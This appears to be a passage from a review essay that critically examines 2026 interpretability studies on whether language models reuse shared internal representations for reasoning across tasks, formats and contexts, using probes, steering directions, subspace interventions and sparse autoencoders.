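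A probe that transfers has found a direction that correlates with the property in both tasks, but only an intervention can show whether the model uses that direction. If later layers ignored the first entry, deleting it would not change any answers, even though the probe could still read validity from it perfectly. The probe might also be reading something that merely accompanies validity, such as the length of the argument.

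### Which parts of a solution contain the answer

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, tested probes across 25 tasks with the instruction-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The tasks are GSM8K, StrategyQA (true-or-false questions that need several unstated steps) and 23 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, with 9,120 questions in total. They labelled activations as follows:

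1. The model solves a question with a chain of thought, and the researchers save its activation at every token it writes.
2. They ask the same question again, with an instruction to give only the answer.
3. At the end of this direct prompt, they replace the model's activation at one late layer with a saved activation, and let the model continue.
4. If it now answers correctly, the saved activation counts as "recovering", and otherwise as "failed".

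On average, 17% of Llama's saved activations and 28% of Qwen's were in the recovering class. A probe was trained for each task to distinguish the two classes, and the table gives each probe's average AUROC.

| Tested on | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from the same task | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Another task of the same reasoning type | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| A task of a different type | 0.65 | 0.62 |

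The six types are arithmetic, logical, temporal, spatial, causal and linguistic. In each model, transfer was above chance for 587 of the 600 pairs of different tasks, so recovering activations have something in common across very different material. The similarity is fairly weak, since an AUROC of 0.65 means the probe ranks a recovering activation above a failed one 65% of the time.

Position in the solution doesn't explain the transfer. Activations from early in a solution recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could do well by estimating how much the model has written. To test this, Mehrafarin and Konstas trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. These probes could learn only how success varies with position, and on other tasks they scored just 0.52 for Llama and 0.51 for Qwen.

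The form of the answer is harder to rule out as an explanation. At such a late layer, the activation largely determines the next word. The model can then write up to 400 tokens, and a continuation without a readable answer counts as failed. The probes may therefore partly detect whether the next word begins a useful continuation, which could look similar in tasks with similar answers. In Llama, probes transferred least well between arithmetic and the other reasoning types, with AUROCs of 0.55 to 0.63 in either direction, and only the three arithmetic tasks have numerical answers. Grouping the tasks by answer format as well as by reasoning type would show which matters more.

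### Directions that may contain the answer

Mehrafarin and Konstas next used the labels to change the model's behaviour. For each question, they averaged the recovering activations (c⁺) and the failed ones (c⁻), and computed

d = c⁺ − 0.5 c⁻.

They then rotated the last activation of the direct prompt once so that it pointed along d, without changing its length. The table gives average accuracy over the 25 tasks and the average number of tokens written.

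| Condition | Llama: accuracy | Llama: tokens | Qwen: accuracy | Qwen: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 46% | 1 | 52% | 1 |
| Chain of thought | 69% | 197 | 77% | 245 |
| Question's own direction d | 85% | 19 | 86% | 19 |
| Question's failed average c⁻ | 9% | 4 | 16% | 6 |
| Average of d over the whole task | 46% | 8 | 50% | 15 |

A single rotation thus did better than the full solution the direction came from, with about a tenth of the text. The direction d, which Mehrafarin and Konstas call task-solving, may simply contain the answer, because they needed the correct answer to label the activations. On a question whose answer is "true", they label an activation as recovering if it makes the model output "true" and as failed if it makes the model output "false". The direction d will then push the model towards "true" even if it contains nothing about how to work that out.

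Results on short-answer tasks fit this explanation. On Boolean Expressions, where the model evaluates formulas such as "not (True and False)", Llama reached 100% accuracy while writing only three tokens per question. Rotating towards the failed average gave 7%, while guessing would give about 50%. An uninformative direction would not produce so many errors, unless most of the responses contained no readable answer.

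Arithmetic problems are harder to explain this way. On Multistep Arithmetic, Llama wrote 55 tokens per question and reached 82%, compared with 66% for its chain of thought. In one GSM8K problem, Ali has $21 and receives half of Leila's $100. With the direct prompt the model answered 121, but with the direction it wrote "$21 + $50 = $71", so it seems to have calculated the answer rather than copied it. The selection still gives the direction an advantage, though. A typical solution to a Multistep Arithmetic problem provided 142 activations, of which about 11% led to the right answer, and 99% of the questions had at least one that did. Choosing the successes with an answer key resembles the oracle ensemble of Hu and colleagues, which counted a problem as solved if any of three models solved it.

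A control with swapped answers would help settle this. Researchers could pick a wrong answer for each question and build a direction from the activations that produce it. If the model then gave the wrong answer about as often as it now gives the right one, the directions would encode answers. For arithmetic, they could also apply a question's direction to a problem with the same steps but different numbers. The direction should help with the new problem if it encodes a method, or produce the old answer if it encodes that answer.

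The task average fails, as we would expect if the directions carry answers. Suppose each direction has two entries, one for a method that all questions share and one for the answer, so that "true" questions have (1, 4) and "false" ones (1, −4). With equal numbers of each, the answers cancel and the average is (1, 0), which keeps only the method. If the method were enough to improve accuracy, the average direction would improve it.

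Accuracy rose by more than ten points only on the two arithmetic tasks where direct answers are almost always wrong. In Llama, it rose from 0% to 48% on Multistep Arithmetic and from 9% to 32% on GSM8K, and Qwen's gains were similar. Writing out steps also helps most on these tasks, so the shared part may do little more than make the models write out their steps. Even less was shared across tasks. When Mehrafarin and Konstas applied each task's average direction to the other tasks in Qwen, accuracy fell below the direct prompt in 465 of the 600 pairs.

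However, the test puts any shared method at a disadvantage. A full rotation discards the original direction of the direct prompt's activation and any information it held about the particular question. The question's own direction restores such information, but the task average cannot. Adding the average to the original activation, instead of replacing its direction, would be a fairer test.

### The same concept in prose, code and mathematics

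Several directions span a subspace, which contains every mixture of them. In *Beyond Language*, Yuan and Su (2026) looked for a subspace that represents a reasoning concept the same way in every format. They wrote 324 short texts covering 18 concepts, including modus ponens (from "if P then Q" and "P", conclude "Q"), greatest common divisors and mental rotation. Each concept has three examples in each of six formats: English, Chinese, French, Python, mathematical notation and a structured list of steps. They tested five base models with 1.6 to 8 billion weights.

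To find the subspace, they averaged each concept's activations over all formats and examples, then kept the ten directions along which the resulting 18 points differ most. With the full activations, a classifier trained on one format identified the concept in a different format 33–60% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. Within the ten-dimensional subspace, its accuracy rose to 53–72%.

The classifier may have recognised topics rather than kinds of inference. A problem about compass directions mentions north and east in every language, and a problem about greatest common divisors uses different vocabulary from one about confounding variables. The models also didn't have to reason, because each text already states its conclusion. In the published example of modus ponens, the English text is about rain and wet ground, while the Python version is a general function named "modus_ponens".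 The concept can be identified from that name without understanding the inference.

For a causal test, Yuan and Su copied activations from one format into another while changing only the subspace:

h_new = h_target + BᵀB(h_source − h_target)

The rows of B are the ten directions, and multiplying a difference by BᵀB keeps only the part in the subspace. For example, if activations had three entries and the subspace consisted of the first two, copying from (5, 6, 7) into (1, 2, 3) would give (5, 6, 3). The researchers then counted how many of the model's ten most probable next tokens stayed the same.

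| What they replaced | Top tokens preserved |
|---|---|
| Ten random directions | About 99% |
| Ten concept directions | 90–96% |
| The ten directions with the most variation | 60–74% |
| The whole activation | 44–56% |

Yuan and Su conclude that the concept subspace is "causally sufficient for cross-form reasoning", but an intervention that did nothing would score 100% on this measure, and the random directions came close to that. They point out that removing the concept directions changes the model's predictions, so the model uses them for something. The change was modest in Llama-3.1-8B, at 0.06 on a measure of how far the predictions move, compared with 1.3 for removing five directions that separate the formats. Each model's preserved share lies above its published 95% interval, so the share and the interval probably describe different sets of layers.

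High preservation could mean that the source and target share a representation, because they express the same concept and swapping equal contents should have no effect. It could also mean that the swapped directions hardly affect the output. A better test would copy the subspace from a *different* concept and check whether the output changes to match. For instance, the model might be given "if P then Q" and "not Q" while its concept subspace is copied from a modus ponens example. If it then tended to conclude "Q", that would show that the subspace influences inference.

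Some formats were more compatible than others. Replacing whole activations preserved 65 to 73% of the top tokens from English to mathematics, but only 16 to 22% from English to Python. Yuan and Su suggest that models separate descriptions of a result from procedures for computing it. The difference could also come from what usually follows each kind of text, because the measure compares next tokens, and Python restricts those differently than English or mathematics does.

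### One or two dimensions for validity

Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026), in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, used a stricter intervention. They looked for the smallest subspace that lets a model judge simple arguments even after they remove all variation outside it. Each argument has a rule, such as "if the desk is cool, then it is pink", a fact and a conclusion. The model replies 1 for valid or 2 for invalid.

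| Fact | Conclusion | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The desk is cool | It is pink | Valid |
| The desk is not cool | It is not pink | Invalid |
| The desk is pink | It is cool | Invalid |
| The desk is not pink | It is not cool | Valid |

No single cue determines the verdict, so a model has to combine which half of the rule the fact concerns with whether the fact affirms or denies that half. Counting negations doesn't work either, because other arguments have a negation in the rule itself ("then it is not pink").

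At a chosen layer, the intervention replaces every activation h by

μ + UUᵀ(h − μ),

where μ is the average activation over unrelated text and the columns of U are the directions to keep. Kean and Boix-Adsera adjusted U until the altered model's predictions matched those of the normal model. Two directions were enough at layer 22 of Qwen3-8B, and a single one at layer 21 of Gemma-4-12B. They then tried the opposite, removing only those directions. The table gives accuracy averaged over the two models.

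| Test arguments | Normal model | Only the subspace kept | Only the subspace removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New content in familiar wordings | 99% | 99% | 51% |
| Unfamiliar ways of stating the rule | 97% | 96% | 50% |
| Invented words | 97% | 96% | 51% |

Removing the subspace left performance on factual questions, word recall, one-digit multiplication and predicting ordinary text largely intact, while keeping only the subspace ruined it. This is unusually clear evidence that the effect is selective, because it rules out general damage. The unfamiliar wordings included statements about sets and the word "whenever", so the same small subspace is used for several ways of expressing a conditional rule.

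The reply format could have produced a similar pattern, since many of the tasks use the same labels, 1 and 2. Kean and Boix-Adsera checked this by asking the same factual questions with either 1 and 2 or A and B as labels. At the last layer they studied in Qwen, removing the logic subspace reduced accuracy on the 1/2 version to zero but didn't affect the A/B version, so the subspace there evidently controls the labels. Removing the subspace at layer 22 didn't have this effect, so that subspace must represent something more specific to the arguments.

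The subspace may carry the verdict on whether an argument is valid, rather than the inference that produces it. In both models, it appears at about the depth where a probe can first read validity almost perfectly. In Qwen, activations inside it separate cleanly into valid and invalid. If earlier layers have already worked out that an argument is valid, one or two numbers are enough to pass the result on, and deleting them would reduce accuracy to chance even if the model could still perform the deduction. In Gemma, the activations instead cluster by the form of the argument, so later layers may still do part of the work of judging validity.

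PrOntoQA, a test of longer deductions, gives a mixed result. A model reads statements such as "All blints are snicks" and "Hannah is a blint", and has to decide whether Hannah is a snick. Both keeping only the logic subspace and removing it affected performance. If the subspace contained everything the model needs for deduction, keeping only that subspace should have been enough. Qwen's results are not very informative, because its normal accuracy was only 73.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. It had scored 99.8% on an earlier version in which every false question named a category missing from the premises, so the model could succeed by matching words.

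Asking models to produce a conclusion instead of judging one would separate verdict from inference more directly. If removing the subspace left a model able to complete "The desk is cool, therefore" but unable to call the completed argument valid, the subspace would carry the model's verdicts. Researchers could also fit a subspace to judgements of whether explanations are plausible and check whether it overlaps with the validity subspace. No such comparison has yet connected these subspaces to abduction or induction.

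### A shared workspace

A representation can also be reusable because many processes have access to it, even if it performs no inference itself. Psychologists call such a shared resource a global workspace. According to the summary by Kean and Boix-Adsera, *Verbalizable representations form a global workspace in language models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) identifies a sparse set of representations that a model can put into words, called the J-space. The J-space supports explicit reports and flexible inference, but the model can parse text and make routine inferences without it.

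This would be sharing across tasks, but not the kind that the theory of meta-abilities describes. A workspace could hold "today is a holiday" for use in a deduction, a translation or a joke, while separate machinery carried out each task. Damage to the workspace could also impair several kinds of difficult reasoning together, which might look like the loss of a general reasoning ability. Kean and Boix-Adsera propose checking whether their simple arguments depend on the J-space or take a separate route.

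### Paintings, beliefs and hypotheses

A solver who assumes something for the sake of argument has to keep the assumption apart from the facts. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) studied how models keep contexts like these separate. A typical text reads "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green." Other versions put the second colour in a belief, a dream, the past or a hypothetical situation. The main models, Qwen2.5-3B, Pythia-2.8b and Falcon3-3B, come from three unrelated families.

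The researchers used distributed alignment search, which finds a subspace by intervention. They copied the part of an activation inside a candidate subspace from one text into another, and adjusted the subspace until the copy made the model name the colour from the alternative context. They then applied the finished subspace, unchanged, to other kinds of context. If F is how often the answer changes as intended, the transfer index is

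(F_other − F_random) / (F_same − F_random),

where F_other is for other kinds of context, F_same for the kind used in training and F_random for a random subspace of the same size. If these rates are 0.83, 1.00 and 0.37, the index is 0.46 / 0.63, or 0.73.

| Model | Average index | Range over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.73 | 0.67–0.78 |
| Pythia-2.8b | 0.89 | 0.88–0.89 |
| Falcon3-3B | 0.71 | 0.66–0.74 |

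Steele and colleagues decided in advance to count transfer of 0.7 or more as a unified mechanism. Two of the models barely pass, and some of their runs fall below 0.7, but transfer in all three models is far above that of random subspaces. This test requires a specific change in the output, unlike the preservation test in *Beyond Language*, so a subspace that did nothing would fail.

A further control tested whether the copied subspace contains the answer itself. In three sizes of Qwen, the researchers copied the subspace from a text whose painting had a different colour. The receiving model usually named the colour of the painting in its own text, and gave the copied text's colour in at most 13% of cases. The subspace therefore mainly encodes where to look rather than what to answer. The directions from Mehrafarin and Konstas need a comparable check.

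Every text contrasts reality with a single alternative, so the shared subspace could be only a switch between "real" and "not real". A text with one colour in a painting and another in Alice's belief would show whether the subspace can also choose between two alternatives. Steele and colleagues leave this open. Their texts also follow templates, and the tests across contexts use models of about three billion weights.

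A related experiment shows how a representation can be readable but irrelevant to inference. The text gave an object's colour and a rule that blue and green objects go to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. In Qwen, one subspace always changed the colour the model reported but never the person it chose. Another changed the person every time and the reported colour in 32% of tests. A researcher who probed the first subspace could read the colour accurately and wrongly conclude that the model used that representation to apply the rule. The separation was weaker in Falcon3, where the colour-reporting subspace also changed the person in 49% of tests. Pythia could not apply the rule at all.

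The results also depend on how a direction is found. In Qwen, a direction computed from the difference between average activations changed the answer in 58% of tests, the same as a random direction. A single direction learned by distributed alignment search changed it in 88%, and four learned directions changed it in 100%. So when an averaged direction fails, as in the experiment with task averages, a shared direction may still exist. But a search this flexible might find a direction that controls the output even though the model doesn't normally use it, which is why the transfer to other contexts and the random controls are important.

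### Sparse autoencoders

The methods so far need researchers to choose a property or a task in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a long list of features from the activations themselves, and describes each activation with only a few of them. A common version computes

z = the K largest entries of ReLU(W₁h + b₁), with all others set to zero,

ĥ = W₂z + b₂,

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training adjusts the weights so that the reconstruction ĥ is as close as possible to h. Suppose the list contains three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) could be 3 times the first plus 4 times the second, or 5 times the third alone. If K is 1, the autoencoder has to use the third. Researchers then name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

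Such a name is only a guess about what those texts have in common. A feature called "deduction" might respond to valid inferences, to the word "therefore" or to the layout of a proof.

*UniCog* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2026) used sparse features to compare abilities in six models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-8B. It analysed eight kinds of variant from CogMath, which rewrites mathematics problems to test different abilities. For example, CogMath paraphrases a problem, adds irrelevant conditions, leaves out a necessary one or asks for the reasoning in reverse.

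Any two variants shared 82 to 97% of their active features. The unshared features could identify the variant with a precision of 0.72. Liu and colleagues describe this as a shared reasoning core with ability-specific signatures. This resembles the mix of broad abilities and narrow skills that some other evidence suggests.

However, these features summarise the internal state of a separate, much smaller model as it read the six models' solutions, rather than the activations of the six models themselves. The method can therefore include GPT-4o, whose activations are not public. Liu and colleagues justify the substitution by showing that the smaller model predicts the others' text well. Even perfect prediction would not establish that two models compute the text in the same way, so the shared core is mainly a finding about written solutions. The match with Qwen3-8B is also loose. If the reported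 divergence of about 1.6 uses natural logarithms, the smaller model typically gives Qwen's tokens about a fifth of the probability that Qwen does.

### Words that activate reasoning features

Ma and colleagues (2026) raise a broader objection to reasoning features found with sparse autoencoders, which is that many may respond to particular tokens rather than to reasoning. They inserted a few tokens associated with each candidate feature into text that involved no reasoning. This activated 45 to 90% of the candidates, depending on which of 22 configurations of model, layer and dataset they tested.

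The activity of a feature that responds to the word "therefore" isn't evidence that the model is making an inference. If law, medicine and mathematics all use the word, they will share the feature regardless of how the model solves problems in each. The feature may still help with reasoning, since a model may need to recognise that a conclusion is coming.

*UniCog* includes two comparisons, but neither resolves this objection. Random sets of features would overlap by 3.57%, so the observed overlap is not due to chance. The overlap with WikiText-103, a collection of encyclopedia articles, was 53.3%, so more than half of the features also occur in ordinary prose. The gap between 53% and at least 82% could reflect reasoning, but encyclopedia articles also differ from mathematical solutions in vocabulary, symbols and layout. In addition, the variants are rewritings of the same problems, and the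 smaller model was trained on about 860,000 mathematical solutions, so we would expect it to react similarly to all of them.

Liu and colleagues could learn more by inserting typical solution words into WikiText passages and measuring how far the overlap rises. They could also shuffle the sentences of real solutions, which keeps the vocabulary but destroys most of the argument. If the overlap stayed above 80% for shuffled solutions, the shared core would have little to do with reasoning. Even if it fell, they would need to intervene on the original models to show that the features affect their answers.

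### Reused computations and shared correlates

The context-selecting subspace is the strongest candidate for a reused computation. Researchers fitted it on one kind of context, and it changed answers predictably in other kinds far more often than random subspaces did. The logic subspace also affects behaviour across different wordings and vocabularies, but it could be a shared pathway for verdicts already computed by separate processes. These are the only results here in which the same directions clearly control a model's behaviour in situations they were not fitted on.

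So far, the transferable probes and the features in *UniCog* have only been shown to be correlates shared between tasks. In *Beyond Language*, removing the concept subspace has some effect, but the experiments don't show that the subspace carries an inference from one format to another. The directions for single questions change answers dramatically, but they haven't been shown to contain anything that different questions share.

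Choosing between reality and a painting is useful for reasoning, but it is closer to an elementary operation that deduction, induction and abduction may all need than to any one of them. For example, a solver may need it to test a hypothesis that conflicts with a known fact. The validity subspace is closer to deduction, but only for one-step arguments that a model judges without writing anything down. Neither study tests whether a subspace fitted on logical arguments controls deductions about law or biology, so the central claim about meta-abilities remains untested by this method.
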